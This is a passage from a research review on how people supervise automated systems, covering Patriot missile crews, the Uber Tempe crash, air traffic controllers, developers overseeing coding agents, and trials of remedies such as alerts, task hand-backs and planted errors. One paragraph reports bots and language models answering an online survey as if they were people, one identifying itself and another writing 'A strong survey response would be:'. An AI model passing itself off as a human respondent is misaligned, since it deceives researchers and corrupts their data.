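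The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot units worked mostly autonomously and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. According to board figures reported by SpaceNews, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of major combat, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles. If a system wrongly labelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every missile label would be wrong nearly a third of the time. *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment* (Hawley, 2008) reports that friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of actual Patriot engagements.

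In early 2004 the general in charge of air defence artillery asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into crew performance. He was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) sets out the laboratory's thinking in a guide for commanders, designers and trainers.

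Hawley and colleagues argue that air defence operators had become supervisors of automated processes, though nobody understood well what the job involved or how to prepare people for it. Operators who believe the system is always right may skip checks they would otherwise make. Automation also tends to make crew members interact less, so their ability to coordinate may have weakened by the time they need it.

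Hawley and colleagues put much of the problem down to training. The official inquiries had criticised the Army for "rote drills", which Hawley and colleagues summarise as learning to do Y when you see X. Trainees learned the facts about air defence and which buttons to press, but got little practice in working out what a situation called for. Hawley and colleagues wanted realistic scenarios, feedback after each one and enough time to build expertise. They also cite research recommending that training cover how reliable a system is and why it fails, so that operators trust it to the right degree.

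This seems reasonable, but Hawley and colleagues did not test whether crews trained this way would have held fire. Judgement also takes time, and ballistic missile attacks unfold so quickly that Patriot units used their fully automatic mode against them. An operator with a few seconds to check a label faces something close to Bainbridge's "impossible task".

The Patriot cases also involve a different failure from the one in Tempe. The crews were criticized mainly for trusting the system's output, which people can do while staring at the screen, so a camera that chimes when someone looks away would not help.

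The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. Hawley led the Army's internal efforts to improve vigilance among Patriot operators. The introduction to his later report, *Patriot Wars*, attributes the incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

### What investigations leave out

Investigators rarely study how supervisors behave when nothing goes wrong. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the NTSB analysed where the operator looked on one of those trips. If many operators watched their phones without incident, she was unlucky as well as careless. The rarer the habit was, the more the crash reflects her own conduct rather than the job. Uber caught 18 operators watching their phones, so she was not the only one, but that count doesn't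 show how common the habit was.

Successful interventions are also easy to miss. In an earlier incident, an Uber operator who was evidently watching took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, and hit a parked car instead. The NTSB mentions the case because of the collision, and it might not have been counted otherwise.

Hindsight makes the operator's mistakes look more obvious than they were. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the events in Tempe were predictable "except for the exact time and place". But a supervisor needs to know the time and place, and the operator there had presumably seen little reason on her 73 earlier trips to expect a death on the next one. Complacency is especially hard to diagnose, because after an accident almost any amount of checking looks like too little. It is easy to call a driver complacent for watching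 a television show at the wheel, but much harder to judge a Patriot operator who believed a label that was usually right.

The largest gap in this evidence is that it includes no rate to compare with manual operation. Drivers of ordinary cars also kill pedestrians while looking at their phones, pilots missed radio calls before autopilots existed, and night workers of all kinds fall asleep. These investigations show that supervisors can stop watching, sometimes alongside colleagues who have stopped too. They can't show that supervisors do so more often than people in active control, or that the resulting accidents outnumber those that automation prevents. Uber could have supplied part of the answer by reviewing a random sample of the videos it was already recording of its operators, to see how often they looked away on ordinary trips.

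## What supervisors say in surveys and interviews

Unlike accident investigations, surveys and interviews also reach supervisors whose shifts go smoothly, and they are the most direct way to find out whether supervisors mind the work. Air traffic controllers have mostly described a change that is only partly under way, while software developers are describing the job they now have.

### Controllers who may become monitors

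In a questionnaire by Svensson, Forsell and Lundberg (2021), *Automation, teamwork, and the feared loss of safety*, controllers said they thought automation would make air traffic safer as long as it worked as expected. They also feared losing their skills and situation awareness if their job became monitoring the system and taking over when it failed. These answers are compatible, because the fear is about what happens when the automation fails.

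Svensson and Rönnberg, in *Expected teamwork attributes between human operator and automation in air traffic control*, report what 113 working controllers in Sweden wanted from an automated teammate. The two papers may draw on the same questionnaire, so they are probably not independent. On a scale from 1 to 5, the controllers agreed most strongly that they should be able to trust the automation and to take control from it whenever they wanted. They cared significantly less about being able to hand control over. Almost anyone would want a safety system to be trustworthy, so the answer about trust is little evidence of how much controllers trust the systems they have.

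Respondents were less keen on software that makes decisions without them. Most wanted it to suggest solutions, and they seemed comfortable letting it carry out a solution they had accepted, which is level 5 on Sheridan's scale. They disagreed about monitoring, with one writing "I will not become a monitor over the system" and another "Just let me monitor". Because 91 of the 113 respondents were at least 40 years old, the survey included few of the people who would work with the new systems longest.

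Rieth and Hagemann (2021), in *Veränderte Kompetenzanforderungen an Mitarbeitende infolge zunehmender Automatisierung*, asked about changes that had already happened. In 2019 they interviewed six Swiss and three Austrian controllers by telephone, for 53 minutes on average, along with four pilots who described how the controllers' work had changed. The controllers compared their present systems with the paper strips they once used to track flights by hand.

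All of them said their role was becoming more passive. One described a shift from "active controller" to "monitoring controller", and some called the new way of working "assembly-line work" (both translated from German). They missed the creativity of sorting out complicated air traffic, and worried that they might not cope if the system failed, because they rarely practised working without it.

The software at their centres gathered nearly all the information and warned of conflicts, but the controllers still made the decisions and carried them out. They had therefore begun to feel like monitors well before the stage that worried the Swedish controllers. The passive role still took effort, because they had to learn the system's logic, keep feeding it data and deal with frequent false alarms.

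Nine volunteers are a small sample, and Rieth and Hagemann acknowledge that people critical of automation may have been the most eager to take part. Before the study began, the researchers also expected a shift towards monitoring.

Rieth later drew on interviews, workshops and an online survey in a EUROCONTROL webinar reported by Aviation Today. Controllers were still satisfied with their work, and automation had reduced the effort they spent on coordination, which Rieth counted as a benefit. But the research also identified connection with other people as one of the three things that matter most to controllers at work, along with competence and autonomy. Reducing coordination presumably also removes some of the contact they value.

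### Trying out the job of exception manager

In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) had four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot try to do a future controller's job, where a questionnaire could only have asked them to imagine it. Under Free Flight, controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

Dekker and Woods prepared the group with mock handbook pages setting out the future rules. They then showed them a still radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic, and announced that one aircraft had lost its radio just after reporting that it was starting to climb. Nobody knew how high it was or where it would land. The group worked through the options roughly in this order:

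- Take control of all the incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and might use twice the space needed.
- Have every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance. One controller said he would be too busy to listen.
- Control only the aircraft at the front. The ones behind would remain unpredictable, and mixing the two kinds in one piece of airspace could make things worse.
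- Warn the incoming pilots. The controllers could not say where the silent aircraft was going, so the warning would have meant little.

One controller asked whether they had to do anything at all, and another pointed out that the incoming pilots would have a better view of the aircraft on their own displays.

The group never agreed on when to step in, how many aircraft to control or how much freedom to take from them. Dekker and Woods argue that these choices depend on each other. Early on, controllers can't tell which aircraft will be affected, so they have to restrict many, which is hard to justify and a lot of work. If they wait until the danger is clear, they have time to direct only a few aircraft, and those need detailed instructions.

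Dekker and Woods think that training cannot remove the dilemma of when to step in. An alarm with a fixed threshold only moves that decision into the machine, and the alarm will usually go off too early or too late. Experience may not help much either. Controllers will tend to step in sooner after a close call, but when they step in early, they cannot find out whether they needed to.

This was one small group using unfamiliar rules in an incident designed to be awkward, so it doesn't show how often practised controllers would get stuck. The group also had no time limit, which should have made the problem easier than it would be on shift. The Swedish controllers wanted to be able to take control whenever they liked, but that is of limited use if they can't tell when they should.

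### Mental fatigue among office workers

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey by the consultancy Boston Consulting Group of 1,488 full-time employees of large US companies. Of those who used AI, 14 per cent said they had at some time experienced mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity. The wording of this question, the survey's main one, comes from Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

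Respondents could answer yes after a single bad afternoon. The question also names AI as the cause, which encourages them to blame it for tiredness they might have felt anyway. Nor does the question distinguish overseeing AI from writing with it.

The comparisons between workers are more informative about supervision. People whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds* says that workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15 per cent lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue. Bedard and her co-authors distinguish burnout, which is mainly emotional exhaustion, from a short-term strain on attention and memory. One of them said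 the strain goes away after a break, according to Isarta's *Brain Fry*.

Workers who felt that their employer expected more of them because of AI also had fatigue scores 12 per cent higher, the same difference as for heavy oversight. Those who felt that their employer valued work-life balance had scores 28 per cent lower. All of these are comparisons between different people at one moment, and the jobs that need the most AI oversight may already have been the most tiring before AI arrived.

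Boston Consulting Group advises companies on adopting AI, and consultancies sell the kind of work the study recommends, such as redesigning roles and training staff. That is no reason to doubt the figures, but it may help explain the memorable name for something that only 14 per cent of the AI users reported.

### Developers who feel both relieved and tired

Developers who supervise coding agents report that the agents lighten their workload but that supervising them is demanding. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 of these developers in August and September, half of whom used agents every day. Most said that agents had reduced their workload (83 per cent) and that they found coding more enjoyable (72 per cent). Yet 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding were understanding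 code they had not written, tracking changes across files, sessions and agents, and not knowing whether the output was right.

Half of the respondents reported both a lighter workload and demanding supervision. Both can be true if agents do most of the typing and people do the judging. Wu and her co-authors did not ask how demanding it would have been to write the same code by hand, so the ratings don't show that supervising is harder than programming.

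Results from other surveys are also mixed. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that, among technical staff, more people felt that using agents lowered their cognitive load than felt it raised it. Their ratings were almost unrelated to the hours they thought they had saved (a correlation of 0.11). More than half of the 299 people who answered another question said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week, so some of the checking falls on people who did not choose to delegate the work.

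In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), developers logged 445 tasks during their ordinary work and rated each one. Both cognitive load and productivity were higher with AI. Rating individual tasks relies less on memory than summarizing a year of work, but the developers chose when to use AI and may have saved it for harder work.

| Survey | Who answered | What they rated | Result |
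|---|---|---|---|
| Bedard and colleagues | US office workers | Ever had mental fatigue from excessive AI use or oversight | 14% of AI users said yes |
| Wu, Wermke and colleagues | 203 developers | Mental effort their tasks required | 72% said agents reduced it |
| *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* | Technical staff who used agents | Cognitive load because of agents | 51% lower, 31% higher |
| *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* | Developers logging 445 tasks | Cognitive load of each task | Higher with AI |

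The developers' answers about approval are more worrying than those about fatigue. Agents ask permission for actions such as running commands or reading sensitive files. In the survey of 203 developers, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code were about as likely to do this (61 per cent) as the rest (67 per cent). Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, whereas a safety engineer would want closer review when agents have more autonomy.

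### Asking the machine instead of a colleague

In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). Several said they now ask Claude questions they used to ask colleagues. One estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of their questions went to Claude. About half said that collaboration in their team had not changed, while others said they had less contact with colleagues. Some liked not having to take up a colleague's time. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

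Similarly, public records show that open-source developers worked more on their own once they had an AI assistant. In the interviews, some people missed the contact even when they thought the help had improved. The interviews also suggest that experienced people lose something, which is easy to overlook when the discussion is only about training junior ones.

On average, respondents said they would not have enjoyed doing 44 per cent of their Claude-assisted work themselves, which implies they would have enjoyed roughly 56 per cent. Some said they missed being absorbed in writing code, while one had discovered that he cared about the results and not the coding. Another said that the more excited he was about a task, the less likely he was to use Claude for it. Supervisors who can keep the interesting tasks will presumably mind automation less than those who get whatever the software can't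 handle.

The questionnaire for Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* has no question about colleagues or mentoring, so the findings on those points come from interviews with the first 53 people who responded. The questionnaire also starts by asking for the respondent's name. Employees answering their employer about its own product have reason to be positive, so their regrets are probably more credible than their praise.

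Fiona Fung, who leads the teams behind Anthropic's agents, later noticed the same problem. In June 2026 she said on a podcast that working with agents so much could become "a lonely experience" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*). This is one manager's impression, but it concerns some of the heaviest users of agents.

### Too little to do, or too much

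Controllers dislike becoming passive, and in EUROCONTROL's field study they were more bored when traffic was repetitive. Developers and office workers who oversee AI complain that they have too much to judge. However, the Swiss and Austrian controllers also had extra work, and most developers reported a lighter load.

The number of systems explains little by itself. In the Boston Consulting Group survey, people rated on a five-point scale whether AI had made them more productive. The average rose from 3.3 with one tool to 3.8 with two and 4.1 with three, then fell to 3.7 with four or more. That is still higher than the average with one tool, although Rogelberg wrote that productivity "plummeted" after three. In the four-hour simulator experiment, each volunteer supervised four vehicles but had almost nothing to do.

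Pace is a better explanation of developers' overload, though it may be incomplete. Julie Bedard told Fortune that things were moving too fast for people to process all the information and make all the decisions. But developers, unlike air traffic controllers separating aircraft, can usually let an agent wait. If pace were the only cause, they should be able to relieve their overload by slowing down.

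The difference may arise because developers have the authority to start new work. Controllers handle only the aircraft that airlines send, so any work the software does leaves them with less to do. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27 per cent of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude, and each extra piece gave someone more to check. In the Boston Consulting Group survey, an increased workload was the second main predictor of mental fatigue. The simulator volunteers also gave themselves extra work, though they had far fewer ways to do so.

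If this is right, automation should cause boredom where the amount of work is fixed, and overload where it can grow or where an employer expects it to. No one has tested this by asking both kinds of supervisor the same questions. Wu et al. offer some indirect support. They found that differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy developers gave agents, while differences between activities explained only 2 per cent. Developers seem to decide for themselves how they supervise, to a degree that no controller could.

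An Anthropic employee quoted by Rogelberg described days when everything works and "I can't help but think nothing I do matters", and other days when everything breaks and the employee can't work out why.

Military drone crews would be a poor test of whether underload causes exhaustion, even though their long, quiet missions make them an obvious example of it. Many also work rotating shifts, and some watch people die, so any of these could explain why a crew member reports exhaustion. To isolate boredom, researchers would have to ask about it separately from fatigue and burnout, and compare crews who work the same hours but see different amounts of combat.

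### What people can't report about themselves

People are the best source on whether they are bored or lonely, but they often misjudge how well they are supervising. Controllers in one simulator study did not notice that monitoring had lowered their situation awareness. Wu et al. cite a study in which experienced developers believed that AI had sped them up, although they took 19 per cent longer with it. Survey answers such as "I review most of the code carefully" should be treated with the same caution.

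Memory is another source of error, because the Swiss and Austrian controllers were comparing their present work with a system they had used years earlier, when they were also younger and newer to the job. Surveys also miss people who have already left their jobs. In the Boston Consulting Group sample, 34 per cent of those with mental fatigue from AI intended to quit, compared with 25 per cent of the others. If the fatigued workers leave, a later survey of the same companies could show less fatigue even if the work had not improved.

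Online surveys now also receive responses from bots and language models. Wu and her co-authors received 583 submissions and kept 203. The rejected submissions included 251 that were completed too quickly and five in which the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. One rejected submission contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

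## Trials of ways to keep supervisors engaged

Supervisors can't reliably say what would make them better at their job, though they can say that it is dull. Finding out requires changing one thing about the job and comparing the results. Employers rarely do this, and Uber made all its changes at once after the Tempe crash. The tests of a single remedy have mostly been small and run in simulators, usually with students.

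### Chimes that tell people to look

The idea of timed alerts came from the runner-up in the four-hour drone experiment, who argued about politics but kept turning back to his screen. Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested whether a sound could prompt other people to keep turning back to their screens. Their nine students wore wireless headphones that played a doorbell-like chime at a rate that varied in a regular cycle. Each student supervised the vehicles for four hours with the alerts and four hours without them, on separate days.

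The alerts did not significantly affect how well the students found and destroyed targets, and scores were, if anything, lower with them. The alerts also did not change how much attention the students paid or how busy they were. The students were already giving themselves far more to do than the task required. Some found the chimes confusing because they couldn't see why they should look at a display they had been using for some time.

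The remedy for distraction could do little for these students because they were rarely distracted. They ignored the task 12 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in the earlier experiment, and scored below the American average on a questionnaire about how easily people get bored.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that the alerts may still help more distractible operators, but their evidence is a single student. He ignored the display for 31 per cent of the session with alerts, and his attention rose and fell with the number of chimes. His score was lower with the alerts than without them, but the group's average fell further, so he was above average with the alerts and below average without them. The session with alerts was also his first, so he may have improved with practice.

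The chimes sounded on a fixed schedule, whatever the state of the mission or the student. Uber's later camera system sounds only when the person in the driver's seat looks away, so it at least avoids interrupting someone who is already watching.

### Handing the task back for a while

Another remedy is to give people the work back at intervals. Researchers call this adaptive automation when tasks move between person and machine as circumstances change. Kim's *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition* cites an experiment that shows the problem this is meant to solve. People caught more than 70 per cent of malfunctions when they monitored by hand, but markedly fewer when software did the monitoring and they only had to catch what it missed.

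Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested handing an automated task back to people once. Participants steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation for three half-hour sessions while software handled the engine gauges. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures did so. For everyone else, the software handled the gauges throughout.

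All the groups caught few of the software's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both hand-back groups caught significantly more, and their advantage lasted for the remaining 40 minutes. This is encouraging for such a small change, though it doesn't show whether the benefit would last a whole shift.

A later experiment that returned the task to people for shorter periods was less successful. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) gave students the task for five minutes at a time, with about 20 minutes of automation in between. The students caught more malfunctions and responded faster while they had the task, but the improvement did not last once the task was automated again. Five minutes may be too short, but with 54 students split between six conditions, the experiment could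 also easily have missed a moderate lasting improvement.

Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured where people looked during 90 minutes of similar work. Without planned takeovers, people gradually looked less at software that never failed and more at software that never worked. Takeovers greatly weakened both trends. The first effect is useful, since people who came to trust the software more also looked at it less. The second is less useful, because people should watch a system more closely when it keeps failing. People can also look at a gauge without noticing that it is wrong.

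Switching between manual and automated work could do harm if people struggled each time they resumed the manual work. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, found no sign of this when 24 young adults alternated between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes with one task automated, though ten minutes is far too short for anyone to lose a skill.

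It also matters who makes the switch. In Montgomery's (2001) *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, students controlled water levels in a fictional system, and a computer could take over some of the gauges. When the computer made the switch, students made more mode errors, responding to gauges the computer was already handling. A second experiment reduced these errors by having the computer signal that a switch was due and leaving the student to make it. The radar controller would presumably do better with software that prompts her to take six aircraft than with software that silently returns them.

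*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) found that adaptive automation reliably lowered workload and moderately improved performance across experiments from 2000 to 2025. Lower workload helps when a thunderstorm closes a route, but a supervisor on an empty night shift already has too little to do. Hilburn adds that the evidence that adaptive automation improves monitoring and helps preserve skills has generally come from control and monitoring tasks. Air traffic controllers spend much of their time making decisions, so these benefits may not carry over to them.

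### Software that fails unpredictably

In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues also tested whether people watch software more closely when its reliability keeps changing. Another 24 adults worked in the same simulation, with 16 gauge faults every ten minutes. For one group, the software caught the same number of faults in each ten-minute period throughout, either 14 or 9. For the other, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

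People whose software varied in reliability soon caught more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Those whose software had constant reliability caught few, whatever its level. When the researchers shut the software down for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group. Parasuraman and colleagues think that people quickly form a fixed opinion of automation when its reliability is constant.

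Deliberately making software less reliable to keep supervisors alert is rarely sensible. Suppose the software catches 9 of 16 faults and an alert supervisor catches 80 per cent of the other seven. Together they catch 14.6 on average (9 + 0.8 × 7). If the software catches 14, the supervisor needs to catch only 30 per cent of the other two to reach the same total (14 + 0.3 × 2). When software misses only one fault in 10,000, no amount of extra alertness could make up for added failures. Adding simulated failures is a safer way to keep supervisors alert.

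### Planted threats and fictional aircraft

Real weapons are rare in luggage, so some airports already use software that projects images of firearms and other banned items onto X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. Screeners don't know which threats are simulated until they have identified them. Badea (2021), in *Gamification*, cites work by Hofer and Schwaninger, who found that raising the threat rate in this way improves detection if the images are varied enough.

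People become reluctant to report signals they seldom see, and frequent threats should counteract that. Screeners also get feedback, which they almost never get from real threats. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, cite several studies in which telling people how they were doing improved their vigilance, even after the feedback stopped.

The projected images may also add stress, and too many false threats could dull screeners' reactions to real ones. Screeners cannot opt out. Those who become good at spotting the projected images may be no better at spotting kinds of weapons that aren't in the collection.

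Badea, then a student at Delft University of Technology, adapted the idea for air traffic control. Software controlled all the real aircraft, while the supervisor guided a few fictional ones through the same airspace, keeping them clear of the others. The fictional aircraft were blue and had a different shape to distinguish them from real traffic. This is more honest than hiding them, but it loses much of the airport version's benefit, because recognisable fictional aircraft don't lead supervisors to expect more real failures. They can only keep the supervisor busy and looking at the right part of the screen.

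Sixteen staff and students took part, most without professional controller training. They supervised the traffic for 67 minutes, and half the participants had about two fictional aircraft among roughly 11 real ones. Seven things went wrong during that time, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Then the automation failed, the fictional aircraft disappeared, and everyone controlled the real traffic by hand for nearly 12 minutes.

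Participants with fictional aircraft reported concentrating more, and their mouse activity changed less abruptly when they took over, but some found the fictional aircraft distracting. The two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they reported problems or how efficiently they steered after the failure. After the takeover, two participants, both from the group with fictional aircraft, let aircraft get too close. This happened about nine minutes after the fictional aircraft had disappeared, and Badea sees no grounds for linking the incidents to them.

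Badea's abstract reports that fictional aircraft improved supervisory performance, but every participant in both groups caught all seven problems. The claim seems to rest on reports of odd-looking events that were not on the list of problems. Five of the eight people with fictional aircraft made such reports, against one of the eight without, and Badea takes this as a sign of greater engagement. In signal detection terms, equal hits and more false alarms suggest that people were more willing to report, not that they were better at detecting problems. That willingness is useful where a miss would have serious consequences.

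The test was also too easy to show a benefit. Participants knew that problems would arise, and one occurred about every ten minutes. Many said afterwards that this helped keep them alert.

### Questions about the traffic

In *Situation Awareness Prompts* (2022), Kim, Borst and Mulder, another Delft team, tried to keep supervisors thinking about the traffic by asking them about it. A yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar display about every 100 seconds, and the supervisor had 30 seconds to answer. Easier questions were about things on the screen, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. Harder ones were about what would happen next, such as whether one aircraft would have to overtake another to avoid a conflict.

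Eight staff and students, none of them professional controllers, tried both sets of questions. The automation failed after either 7 or 29 minutes, and they took over by hand. Their workload jumped when they took over, but by less after the harder questions, especially when the failure came late. Which set they answered made no significant difference to how they controlled the aircraft or how safely they did so.

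The experiment compared two kinds of prompt but had no condition without prompts, so it can't show that either is better than none. Participants found the prompts more annoying after an early failure, probably because they were struggling to divide their attention. Kim and colleagues doubt that the tool would suit a working control room, because it distracts people and gives them no practice in controlling aircraft. They think it may be more useful in training.

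### Breaks, rotation and stimulants

Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest worked for Mackworth's participants, but an employer using this schedule would need two people for every position. Air traffic controllers seem to cope with two hours at a position, so the right interval probably depends on the task, and busy controllers may not need Mackworth's schedule.

Rotation, unlike a break from a laboratory clock, requires the next person to learn what is going on. Over an eight-hour day, two-hour turns need three handovers and half-hour turns need 15. People can leave something out at each handover, as the controllers of Northwest flight 188 did. Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves a quarter of an hour to get a feel for the process. If a supervisor needs that long, she will be fully useful for only half of a half-hour turn.

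Some researchers have tried to change the supervisor's state instead of the schedule. Al-Shargie and colleagues review drugs, music, video games and weak electric currents applied to the scalp, and report contradictory findings. In one study, ten minutes of stimulation improved detection in a simulated air traffic control task. In another, half an hour of a stronger current over a different part of the brain worsened reactions. The stimulant modafinil helped pilots who had been awake for 37 hours feel more alert, but this is little evidence that it would help with dull work. It also has side effects, and an employer probably couldn't require staff to take it.

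### Keeping people together

Few researchers have tested ways to preserve the benefits of working with colleagues when automation arrives. The students in Mkrtchyan's study had company, but none supervised alone for comparison. Mosier's experiment tested crews of two and found that the second pilot gave little protection against the computer's mistakes. Few studies have directly tested shared displays or planned briefings for supervisors.

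The Swedish screening trial comes closest to preserving discussion among colleagues on a large scale, because the radiologists kept their consensus meetings. But the trial compared entire procedures for reading mammograms, so its results don't show how much the meetings contributed.

There is slightly more evidence for leaving some decisions to people. Badea cites work by Mercer and colleagues in which controllers had better situation awareness when they helped detect conflicts that software then resolved. In the story-writing experiment, students who planned the story before approving the AI's drafts lost less of their sense of partnership than those who only approved drafts. These arrangements preserve a person's own role in the work but don't restore the role of a human colleague.

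A useful experiment would have some supervisors work a long, quiet shift alone and others work it in pairs, with half of the pairs sharing the same display and half seeing different information. This would separate the benefit of company from the benefit of an independent check. The researchers would need to measure both boredom and missed faults, because a colleague might relieve boredom without reducing the number of faults missed.

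### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. They propose a long list of remedies, drawn largely from research on automation and human-computer interaction, but test none of them. Much of the list falls under four headings.

One proposal is to add friction to oversight. Overseers would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, answer questions at important moments, such as what evidence would change their mind, and explicitly verify consequential actions. Researchers have tested some such measures with other AI systems, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. More confirmation boxes could also lead developers to approve even more without close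 review, so Mitchell and colleagues want agents to ask only when a decision needs human judgement, and to present related changes together.

Software could monitor reviewers for signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues also propose a new check, which is whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. The experiment with silent defects gives some support for timing reviews, since the programmers who fixed the defects took longer. But people who know they are being timed can leave the window open. Mitchell and colleagues recognise this risk, and also warn that employers could use the data to judge staff.

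They would also plant known errors in the agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them, and a miss could trigger a break or retraining. This is one of the better-supported ideas on the list because it closely resembles projecting images of weapons in baggage screening. Unlike a projected gun, a planted error in a program could do real damage, so someone has to make sure it is removed if the overseer misses it.

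**Unaided practice.** People would regularly do the underlying task without AI, to keep the expertise they need to judge its work. The hand-back experiments are the nearest controlled tests, but they measured monitoring over an hour or two, while skills fade over months or years. United Airlines' experience with extra manual flying is more relevant. Office workers may be less willing than pilots to practice unaided. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, motivation fell when people went back to working without ChatGPT.

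Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers take enforced breaks, share long tasks between several people, and alternate between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. Unlike asking a tired overseer a searching question, these measures don't depend on that person's judgement. The proposal doesn't specify how long people should work before a break, and Mackworth's half-hour is a poor guide to reviewing code.

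### The remedies compared

Most of the tests below lasted no more than a few hours, so they can't show whether a remedy still works once people are used to it.

| Remedy | Target | Size and realism of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed alerts | Attention | 9 students, simulated vehicles, two four-hour sessions | No overall gain, some confusion |
| One ten-minute hand-back | Attention | Simulated flight tasks, 90 minutes | More failures caught afterwards |
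| Repeated five-minute hand-backs | Attention | 54 students, simulated flight tasks | Better during manual work, not afterwards |
| Varying the software's reliability | Attention | 24 adults, simulated flight tasks | Over 80% of missed faults caught, but impractical |
| Projected threat images | Attention | Baggage screening, in use at some airports | Better detection with varied images |
| Fictional aircraft | Attention and motivation | 16 staff and students, simplified air traffic control | More concentration, no better control |
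| Questions about the traffic | Attention | 8 staff and students, simplified air traffic control | Harder questions eased the takeover, no better control |
| Half-hour breaks | Attention | Mackworth's clock | Performance fully restored |
| Planning before approving | Motivation | 285 students writing stories with AI | Less loss of partnership than with approval alone |
| Two-pilot crews | Team exchange | Professional pilots in a simulator | Crews still missed what the computer missed |
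| Shared displays and planned briefings | Team exchange | Few direct tests | Unknown |
| Friction, reviewer monitoring, unaided practice and rotation for AI agents | Attention and skill | Position paper, no test of its own | Argued for, with indirect support for some parts |
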